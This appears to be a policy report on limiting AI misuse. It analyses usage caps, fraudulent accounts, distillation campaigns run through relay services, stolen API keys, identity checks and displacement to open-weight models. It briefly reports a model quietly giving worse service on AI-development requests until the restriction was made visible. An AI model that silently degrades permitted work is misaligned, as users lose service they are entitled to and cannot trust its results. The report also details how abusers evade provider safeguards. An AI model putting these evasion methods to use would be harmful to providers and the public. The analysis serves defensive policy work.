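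When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Many platforms block numbers that businesses can rent cheaply in bulk over the internet, but a number on a physical SIM card looks much like an ordinary customer's. If buyers also had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise the average US price from $0.26 to $1.24 per working account.

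Earlier evidence from Google suggests that a platform can affect these prices. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers had used free internet calling services to avoid the intended cost of phone numbers, and prices across the market fell by 30% to 40%. The fall lasted until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. The timing suggests that Google's action raised prices, but the study was not a controlled test.

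Each of these figures is only part of the price of an AI account. Paid API access also requires a working payment method, and the provider charges for queries whichever account sends them. The calculation above therefore covers only the extra cost of evading the cap, and phone verification is only part of that cost.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known use of multiple accounts against an AI provider was for distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories needed another way to get access even to send a few queries.

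Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average account contributed only about 670 exchanges in total, which a programmer sending 100 queries a day would reach in a week. Usage varied widely, though, and Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

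Most of this traffic came through relay services, resellers that pass customers' queries to a model through a pool of accounts they control. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

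In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. But the second exceeds the first by 122 million, which would take 40 days even at the campaign's peak rate. Either Alibaba stayed near that peak for much of June and July, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it.

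Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. These totals are much larger than those in February, even though Anthropic had by then strengthened its checks on several types of account that fraudsters often used. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans and checks didn't end the campaigns.

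### Use per account

Anthropic gives enough detail about four of the operations to estimate how heavily they used each account.

| Operation | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai), over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
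| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

The figure for Zhipu assumes that all the exchanges in one part of its operation went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic mentions. All four figures also leave out other traffic on the same accounts, which a cap would count. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried queries for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the accounts may have been busier than the figures show.

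A cap of 100 queries a day per account would have restricted Alibaba and Zhipu. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. Verifying the other 26,500 by phone, at $0.26 each, would have cost about $6,900. If each answer was worth even a tenth of a cent, Alibaba would have collected $3,000 worth of answers a day and recovered that cost in less than three days. Managing 30,000 accounts also seems feasible, since Anthropic had already counted 25,000 in Alibaba's spring campaign.

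The same cap would probably not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot. Moonshot's operation was unusual because the queries came from its own customers. According to Anthropic, people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model were sometimes getting answers from Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. To limit accounts that sent fewer than six queries a day, Anthropic would have needed a cap so low that hardly anyone could use Claude for work.

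Per-minute limits are too high to explain why the operators used so many accounts. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute for Fable 5.2, so one account could in principle send 5.76 million very short requests a day, almost twice Alibaba's peak. Spending caps are a better explanation. That tier caps each account at $500 a month, so 3,500 accounts could together spend $1.75 million a month, or about two cents for each of 90 million exchanges. But even without caps, the operators would have needed many accounts to keep working when some were banned and to hide the connection between their queries.

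### The evidence for the accusations

All the counts above come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how many accounts belonged to each company.

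On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes its finding that the companies spread their operations over several providers and platforms "to avoid single-point detection". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another.

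None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September accusations, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites Bloomberg. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times. Anthropic also considers distillation in general legitimate, and the ministry's defense of it doesn't address whether the companies used false accounts.

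Some independent researchers have been sceptical too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model in July. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). That makes the general accusation more credible but doesn't confirm how many accounts anyone used.

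### Relay services

A relay service saves its customers the trouble of opening accounts. Many customers have harmless reasons for using one, such as living in a country where the provider doesn't sell access or wanting a lower price.

Okta, which sells login software and so has an interest in stricter sign-up checks, found services that offered discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. One charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token and had 872 active users. Okta thinks the half-dozen or so services it found are a small part of the market and that Chinese-language services are much larger.

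Relays can charge so little partly because some of their accounts come with free credit. In July 2026, Amazon gave new customers of its cloud service $100 of credit that they could spend on AI models. A relay that resells this credit at 5% to 15% of the official price takes in $5 to $15 per account. A 26-cent phone verification would use up at most about 5% of that revenue. At those prices, reselling the credit would lose money if opening an account cost more than $15. The cloud company's offer in effect funds the evasion, and the model's developer can't end that offer by itself.

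Free trials attract attempts to open accounts in bulk. Okta logged over 105,000 suspicious attempts to sign up with an AI video company, from only 251 network addresses, an average of 418 per address. A limit on sign-ups from each address would have stopped nearly all of them unless the operators had found more addresses. Okta's technical report gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026, which would be about 90 attempts a day. Okta's shorter account, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), gives it as one month, which would be about 3,500 a day.

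Relays weaken a cap even if they have no more accounts than customers. Suppose a relay has 900 customers and 900 accounts, each capped at 100 queries a day, for a total of 90,000. If 880 customers send 20 queries a day, they use 17,600. The other 20 can share the remaining 72,400, or 3,620 each, without any account exceeding its cap. The provider sees 900 moderately busy accounts rather than 20 very heavy users.

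Some relays also sell the exchanges that pass through them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such exchanges. A company that buys transcripts can gather training data without querying the model itself, so a cap on its own use would not affect it.

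Strict limits can also send more ordinary users to relays, since someone who reaches a cap while working on a harmless project has a reason to look for a cheaper service without one. If many of them switch, the relay earns more and its harmful queries become harder to pick out.

### Stolen API keys

A thief who steals an API key can use its owner's allowance. Criminals whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Keys belonging to large customers are especially valuable because they have high limits, and some have no monthly spending cap.

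Kirk reports that one software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he had not authorised, and another organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million. Okta also examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which criminals had released on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. The data contained dozens of valid API keys and thousands of still-valid login tokens for technology and AI services. A thief with such a token can use an account whose owner has already passed every identity check.

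A spending cap works better against stolen keys than against fraudulent accounts, because the customer can set it slightly above normal use. A business that spends $300 a month and sets a cap of $500 leaves a thief at most $200 in a normal month. Reaching the cap also alerts the owner that something is wrong. Kirk recommends such caps, which are an unusually good safeguard because they cut off most of the thief's use and almost none of the owner's. A thief with thousands of keys could still take a little from each, but would have to keep stealing new ones.

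### One conversation per account

Some abusers discard accounts before a cap would affect them. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. Each account looked like that of someone who had tried ChatGPT once, so any cap that lets an ordinary user finish one conversation would not have stopped the developer.

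OpenAI still found and banned the accounts through a process that looks for signs of cyber abuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another case, in which a malware developer used a small number of accounts to work on the same code across successive conversations. OpenAI disabled all of those accounts too. We can't tell from either case how many similar operations OpenAI missed.

Opening a new account for every conversation adds friction of its own. Each time, the developer had to sign up and presumably explain the code to ChatGPT again. If that took ten minutes, 100 improvements would have added almost 17 hours of work. That is a nuisance for one person with a long project, but an organised group could automate most of it.

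### What a cap still achieves

An abuser with thousands of accounts has to coordinate them, which leaves traces. In DeepSeek's first campaign, Anthropic found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Across the campaigns, it also saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Each prompt looked harmless by itself, but the repetition revealed the operation.

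Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that links it to its operator, independently of the others. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1%. With 3,500 it is

1 − 0.999^3,500 ≈ 97%

A lower cap means that evading it takes more accounts, which makes detection more likely. But losing those accounts may not be much of a setback. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Phone verifications to replace the first pool would cost about $1,300 at the average US price.

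Caps are probably only part of the reason these traces exist. Anthropic thought DeepSeek had spread its queries to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection, and only the first has much to do with limits. Without a cap, Alibaba might have sent more queries from fewer accounts, but an account that sends hundreds of thousands of queries a day is also conspicuous. A cap has the practical advantage of blocking such heavy use of one account automatically, before anyone investigates.

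A cap can increase the share of use that is harmful if organised abusers evade it while legitimate users obey it. For example, if the cap cuts legitimate use by a fifth and leaves harmful use unchanged, a harmful share of one query in 1,000 rises to about one in 800.

A cap is more of an obstacle to someone acting alone. Opening a new account after each ban could take a person without contacts or technical skill hours or days. A relay can reduce that to minutes and charge less than the provider. But the customer has to trust the strangers who run it, who may substitute a weaker model or disappear when the provider bans their accounts. They can also read and sell every query, so anyone who uses a relay to plan a serious crime gives them a written record of the plan.

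## Can limits be aimed at abusers without burdening everyone else?

A cap burdens the wrong people if organised abusers evade it while everyone else obeys it. A provider could avoid this by restricting only the users most likely to be abusers. Heavy use is the obvious sign of abuse, but many legitimate users are also very heavy users.

### Heavy users who do no harm

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that top researchers reached $23,000 a day. The $500 monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would cover about a fifth of the median researcher's daily use. The same $2,400 would pay for about 240 of the 50-million-token hacking attempts in AISI's experiments, so spending alone would not distinguish a typical OpenAI researcher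 from a criminal who uses AI heavily.

These researchers are unusual because they work for an AI company and don't pay for their own use. But use is also rising in other kinds of work. OpenAI found that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of its coding agent rose 56-fold among its researchers, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in its legal department.

Caps based on normal use also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the researchers' use at API prices. If use doubles every month, a cap set at ten times the median researcher's use would restrict the median researcher after little more than three months.

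Some abusers make little use of each account. In one of the distillation campaigns, the average account sent fewer than six queries a day. A provider therefore needs other evidence, such as what users ask, how they pay and when they are active, and that evidence is often weak.

### Most people a detector flags are innocent

Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them abusers, and a detector that catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 90 abusers and 9,999 innocent people. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent people for every abuser.

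The detector does badly because abusers are so rare. In terms of odds,

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of abusers flagged / share of others flagged)

The odds that a random user is an abuser are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, which raises them only to about 1 to 111.

A short check is much easier to justify than a ban. Suppose it takes five minutes, and 80% of flagged abusers fail it or give up, along with 5% of innocent people.

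| | Abusers | Other users | Abusers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, then fail the check | 72 | 500 | 13% |

The check multiplies the odds by another 16, to about 1 to 7. Most of the people who fail are still innocent, but staff could review 572 accounts by hand far more easily than 10,089. The innocent people who take the check would spend about 830 hours on it in total, compared with more than 83,000 if the provider checked every user.

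This calculation assumes that the detector and the check make independent mistakes, which may not be true. For example, someone who hides their location for privacy might both trigger the detector and refuse to show a passport.

Even the mass ban would count as a safeguard, since it removes 90% of abusers and only 1% of other users, but it would be indefensible because nearly everyone it punished would have done nothing wrong. Friction suits uncertain evidence because a mistake delays an innocent person by a few minutes instead of closing their account. A ban is better when the evidence is strong, since an abuser who passes the check can carry on.

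Published enforcement figures don't show how often providers wrongly ban users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because someone with thousands of fraudulent accounts is more likely to open new ones than to appeal, and an innocent person who had tried Claude only once may not appeal either.

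### Counting linked accounts together

A provider can apply one cap to a group of linked accounts instead of capping each account separately. It links two accounts if they share enough features, such as a payment card, active hours or nearly identical prompts, and then joins linked accounts into groups.

One shared feature is weak evidence that two accounts are linked, because a large service has so many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match on some feature one time in a million, the provider will find about 500,000 false links. Requiring matches on two independent features, each that rare, reduces the expected number to less than one.

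The features are rarely independent. For example, colleagues at a translation agency may share a company card, work the same hours and paste the same instructions into every query.

Network addresses are also becoming less useful as evidence, because fraudsters can use residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Okta warns that blocking these proxies is risky because their addresses often have little or no history of malicious activity. Okta also reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then said it would remove the system because it had developed other detection methods. A time zone is very poor evidence of abuse on its own, since nearly everyone in it is innocent.

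Making linked accounts share one usage cap limits the damage when the link is false. If the provider wrongly grouped three translators, each would have a third of the usual allowance until someone corrected the mistake, but they could all keep working. The same measure would cut a real network of 3,500 accounts, each capped at 100 queries a day, from 350,000 daily queries to 100.

### Identity checks triggered by suspicion

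Checking identity documents can link an account to a person even if the account shares nothing with that person's other accounts. Anthropic uses a light check for everyone and a heavier one for some users. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* explains that new users must enter a six-digit code sent to their phone. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes the heavier check, which requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs this check, which usually takes under five minutes. Users can try again if their photo is blurred, and can ask Anthropic to review their case if they run out of attempts.

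When the checks began in April 2026, a spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). The Miami Herald reports that an Anthropic employee later said a policy update covered a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to contest the flag. That is close to the two-stage test in the example. But Anthropic's help page also allows checks when users want certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks", so users can't be sure what will trigger one.

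According to it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy*, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed for these checks from 8 July 2026 on its Free, Pro and Max plans, but not on its Team, Enterprise or API services. The checks therefore don't cover the API, which programs usually use to send queries in bulk, though Anthropic may vet API customers in other ways.

When Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, it disables the account first and restores it if the user passes an age check, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. This is harder on adults who are wrongly flagged, but it prevents children from using the service in the meantime.

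An identity check ties a usage cap to a person only if the provider also limits how many accounts one person can verify. Anthropic's help page on identity checks doesn't mention such a limit. Without one, someone with a genuine passport could get more usage by opening more accounts, although the provider would have their name if it later found the abuse.

Okta recommends a lighter check that involves no documents. Services would require new users to create a passkey, a login credential that stays on the user's device. Okta argues that this would make opening accounts in bulk uneconomic, and says it hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. But Okta sells passkey software, and fraudsters may have had little reason to create passkeys while so many services let them sign up without one. A passkey also ties an account to a device, so a person with several devices could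 still open several accounts.

### Vetted access for security and biology

Security professionals and biologists often ask for the same things as attackers, so a detector will flag them more often than other users. A provider can vet them in advance by checking who they are, where they work and what they need the model for, then give them higher limits or weaker content safeguards.

Anthropic does something like this by selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, announced in November 2026, is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2.

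Vetting some users also makes the detector more accurate for the rest. If half of the 9,999 innocent people flagged in the example were security professionals and biologists whom the provider could vet and exempt, the detector would wrongly flag only about 5,000 people. Abusers would then make up 1.8% of those flagged instead of 0.9%, which is still far too low to justify banning everyone flagged.

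Vetting does not rule out misuse by someone inside an approved organisation, and an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. A provider can reduce both risks by matching the limits to the approved project. For example, a team approved to test one company's software probably doesn't need enough tokens to test software from 50 companies.

Vetting would also have helped with the bird flu researcher, whose volume of use looked ordinary. An application process could have included questions about which laboratory would do the experiments and who had approved them.

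### Personhood credentials

An identity check reveals much more than a provider needs to enforce a per-person cap. The provider needs to know only whether it has seen this person before, and it can find that out without learning who they are. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose doing this with a personhood credential, which proves digitally that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

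They set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody, including issuers and services that pool their records, should be able to trace a holder's activity from one service to another. One standard method meets both requirements.

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are real and don't already hold its credential. This step may involve documents or a visit in person.
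2. The person's phone creates a secret key *k*. The issuer signs the key in a hidden form, without seeing it.
3. When the person signs up to a service *s*, the phone computes a pseudonym *y* = *F*(*k*, *s*). The function *F* always gives the same answer for the same key and service, but nobody can work back from *y* to *k*.
4. The phone sends *y* with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that *y* comes from a key the issuer has signed. The proof reveals nothing else.
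5. The service checks whether it already has a user called *y*, and applies its cap or ban to that pseudonym.

Someone who tries to open a second account with the same service produces the same pseudonym, *y*. The pseudonym is different at another service, so the two companies can't combine their records. An AI agent could act under its owner's credential, and a thousand agents with one owner would then share one allowance.

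If there are several issuers, a person may be able to get a credential from each. With five issuers, a cap of 100 queries a day per credential still limits each person to 500 a day.

People can also lend or sell their credentials, so an extra account would cost whatever it takes to persuade a real person to part with one. If that were $50, evading a cap with 3,500 accounts would cost $175,000, compared with about $900 for US phone verifications. But the organisers of pseudoephedrine "smurfing" recruited buyers with genuine documents, so a profitable enough operation would probably pay. If the credentials expired, it would have to pay again.

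Credentials reveal nothing about intent. A person planning a poisoning can get one as easily as anybody else.

### China's playtime limits for minors

The largest test of caps tied to a real identity comes from video games. In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021 they could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which cut the maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. Players have to register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

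*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick et al., 2023) examined the 2019 limits using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to make games. The data covered seven billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles in China, from 11 weeks before the limits to 11 weeks after. A profile is one player in one game, so profiles outnumber people in China. The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week.

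Heavy play rose after the limits, from 0.77% of profiles in an average week to 0.88%, an odds ratio of 1.14. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a factor of two would matter in practice. Several other countries saw larger increases over the same weeks, so the limits probably didn't cause the rise. Heavy play also rose after the 2021 limits, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

The main weakness is that the data don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, said that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If they also accounted for 6.4% of heavy play, and the 2019 limits had stopped all of it, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, much less than it varied from week to week. So the study could have missed the effect even if the limits had ended heavy play among minors. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the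 problem but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation.

The data also come mainly from small developers, which may have enforced the rules less strictly than Tencent. Some minors may have moved from larger developers' games to theirs.

Studies that can distinguish minors from adults find a clearer effect. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang used a national survey to compare high-school students aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the 2021 limits. The limits reduced minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day. The sample was small, with fewer than a thousand people in each survey round, and teenagers may not admit to breaking the rules.

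Wang also cites industry figures in which the share of minors who played less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 68% to 75% after the 2021 limits. Sixth Tone reports a similar figure, 76%, from a survey of 250 teenagers and 1,000 parents. About a quarter of minors were therefore still playing three hours a week or more.

App data support the same conclusion but probably exaggerate the effect. In *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, Wang found that use of games on iPhones and iPads fell relative to other apps after the 2021 limits, while social media and e-book apps gained. If minors moved from games to those other apps, the gap widened by more than gaming fell. The data are also estimates of downloads and revenue, and revenue is an imperfect measure of playing time.

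All these comparisons measure what the 2021 limits added to the earlier ones. In *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, Xiao (2025) argues that it is misleading to leave out the 2019 restrictions, which were already in force.

Minors usually got around the limits by borrowing an adult's identity. According to surveys that Wang cites, about a third of minors used a parent's account. Others changed the region of their app store or hid their location with a virtual private network. Zendle and colleagues found no rise in new accounts after the 2019 limits, as one would expect if minors were borrowing existing accounts instead of opening their own. Some tried to buy access. The Cato Institute's *Video Games*, an opinion piece critical of the limits, describes sellers who offered unrestricted accounts to minors, and a 2021 case in which scammers took more than 86,000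 yuan from nearly 3,000 of them, or about 29 yuan (between four and five dollars) each.

The limits seem to have reduced gaming among many ordinary teenagers, but a determined minority carried on. This is discouraging for efforts to prevent AI misuse, because abusers resemble that minority. However, a teenager needs only one adult's identity, often that of someone in the same home who may be willing to help, while a distillation campaign needs thousands of identities. Tying a cap to identity should therefore hinder bulk misuse much more than it hinders one person who can use a relative's identity.

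### Costs to privacy, access and research

Identity checks link a person's passport to everything they have asked a chatbot. The Miami Herald notes that the check on Claude can include a scan of the user's facial geometry, which Illinois law protects as biometric data. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum, doesn't train models on the data and leaves the images with Persona, which may use them only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. But Anthropic will disclose the data if legally required, which could matter a great deal to a dissident. In the example, checking only flagged users exposes 99% fewer people, and personhood credentials would avoid the link.

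Some people can't pass a document check. Anthropic doesn't accept digital identity cards, temporary paper documents or student cards. If 3% of the innocent people flagged in the example had no acceptable document, 300 would lose their accounts. A provider could instead let unverified users keep a small allowance, which would be enough for most everyday questions but not much use for automated fraud.

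Researchers bear an extra burden because studying a danger involves asking about it. In June 2026, AI researchers objected when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 quietly gave worse service for some requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic then made the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reported. It would tell users when a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for any refusal. Passing a request to a weaker model is a lighter measure than a ban, but it has to be visible, because a researcher who tests Fable and unknowingly gets answers from another model could publish wrong results. Vetted access works better for a university laboratory than for an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

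Targeted limits can also favour people with money, since big spenders get higher limits and Anthropic's business plans are exempt from its consumer identity checks. Payment is a poor test of intent, because some subscribers kept using Grok to make abusive images.

Providers can give free credit to people who can't afford high limits, but resellers exploit it. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 of credit, and Anthropic offers them between $25,000 and $100,000. Okta found a service that claimed to fund its discounted access to Claude with startup credit. To help poorer users this way, a provider has to check who they are, which again reduces privacy and makes access harder for people without documents.

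## Does misuse move to other models when one provider adds friction?

Even a well-aimed limit applies only to one company's models, and someone who runs into it can try another company's. Criminologists call this displacement. It can be full, partial or absent, depending on whether all, some or none of the misuse that one provider prevents happens elsewhere instead.

Moving to another model can also change how much harm each use does. Let *d* be the share of the prevented misuse that reappears elsewhere, and *s* the average harm of a displaced use compared with what it would have done on the original model. The friction then keeps this share of its benefit:

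1 − *ds*

If 30% of the misuse moves to a model where it does half as much harm, the friction keeps 85% of its benefit. Even if all of it moved there, the harm would still be halved. But misuse can also do more harm after it moves, because if someone leaves a monitored service and runs a model on their own computer, no provider can interrupt the project.

### What happened when crime prevention hardened a target

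In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks and lighting to make a crime harder or riskier to commit. Crime moved (displacement) in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27%, the fall in crime extended beyond the measure's target (diffusion of benefit).

The 26% is the share of observations in which the reviewers saw evidence of any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to move to other places than was prevented. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which explains how the reviewers coded the data, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions.

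Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" when police concentrated on small areas, and that diffusion of benefits was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* identified 43 studies of measures in larger areas, combined 20 of them in a meta-analysis, and concluded that displacement was not common there either.

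These reviews are good evidence against assuming that prevention only moves a problem elsewhere. But switching models is often easier than moving to another neighbourhood. A burglar who moves has to travel, learn the streets and take unfamiliar risks, while a program's owner can often switch models by changing a couple of lines in its settings. Relay services that offer models from several providers make this even easier, and MiniMax's relay offers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic also lists "multi-model fallback", in which a second model takes over from the first, among the ways that state-linked biology researchers evaded its controls.

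How much misuse moves to other models probably depends on who is responsible for it. Many of those who used Grok to undress strangers in photos did so because the feature was easy to reach, and some would not have bothered to find another tool. Organised groups are more likely to switch, much as the methamphetamine trade turned to Mexican imports, which cancelled most of the effect that US controls had on prices.

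### Two cases from AI providers

Nobody has measured how much misuse moves to other AI models when one provider adds friction. A provider can't normally see what its banned users do next, so the evidence comes from a few cases where users left traces.

A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The wider programme involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own equipment.

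ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, which apparently went ahead anyway. OpenAI doesn't say whether the organisation used another model instead, and with hundreds of staff it may not have needed one. OpenAI concludes more broadly that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

Using several models isn't displacement in itself. The dating-app network used different companies' models for different tasks, and there is no sign that anyone had blocked it from using one model for everything. But an operator who already has access to three providers can move work between them quickly.

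The clearer case of displacement involves the Chinese company Zhipu. Before it released its GLM-5.3 model, its researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises and collected solutions from leading American models for training. They first tried Anthropic's Fable, but its cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results so much that they gave up on it. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

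So the safeguards protected Fable, but the project continued on other models, one of them from Anthropic. The bird flu researcher also switched models, but to weaker Claude ones, which seems to have reduced the harm, since Anthropic thought those models gave limited help. Zhipu may have lost less, because it found another leading model.

In both the OpenAI and Zhipu cases, the obstacle was a content safeguard, not a usage cap. A cap gives users who need volume a similar reason to switch, but a user who is close to finishing might wait until the next day. Both cases also involve groups that kept using the provider that reported them. The provider would have no further records of a group that moved all its work elsewhere or gave up.

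### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's limits, so the better these models are, the less misuse a cap on a closed model can prevent.

The newest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general capability index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

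Other estimates vary with the model and the skill tested. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*, including Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models.

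| Source | Open model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
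| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

A lag of a few months can make a large difference to what an attacker can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

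The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone with bad intentions, the gap between the closed models and Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller in practice than in the tests.

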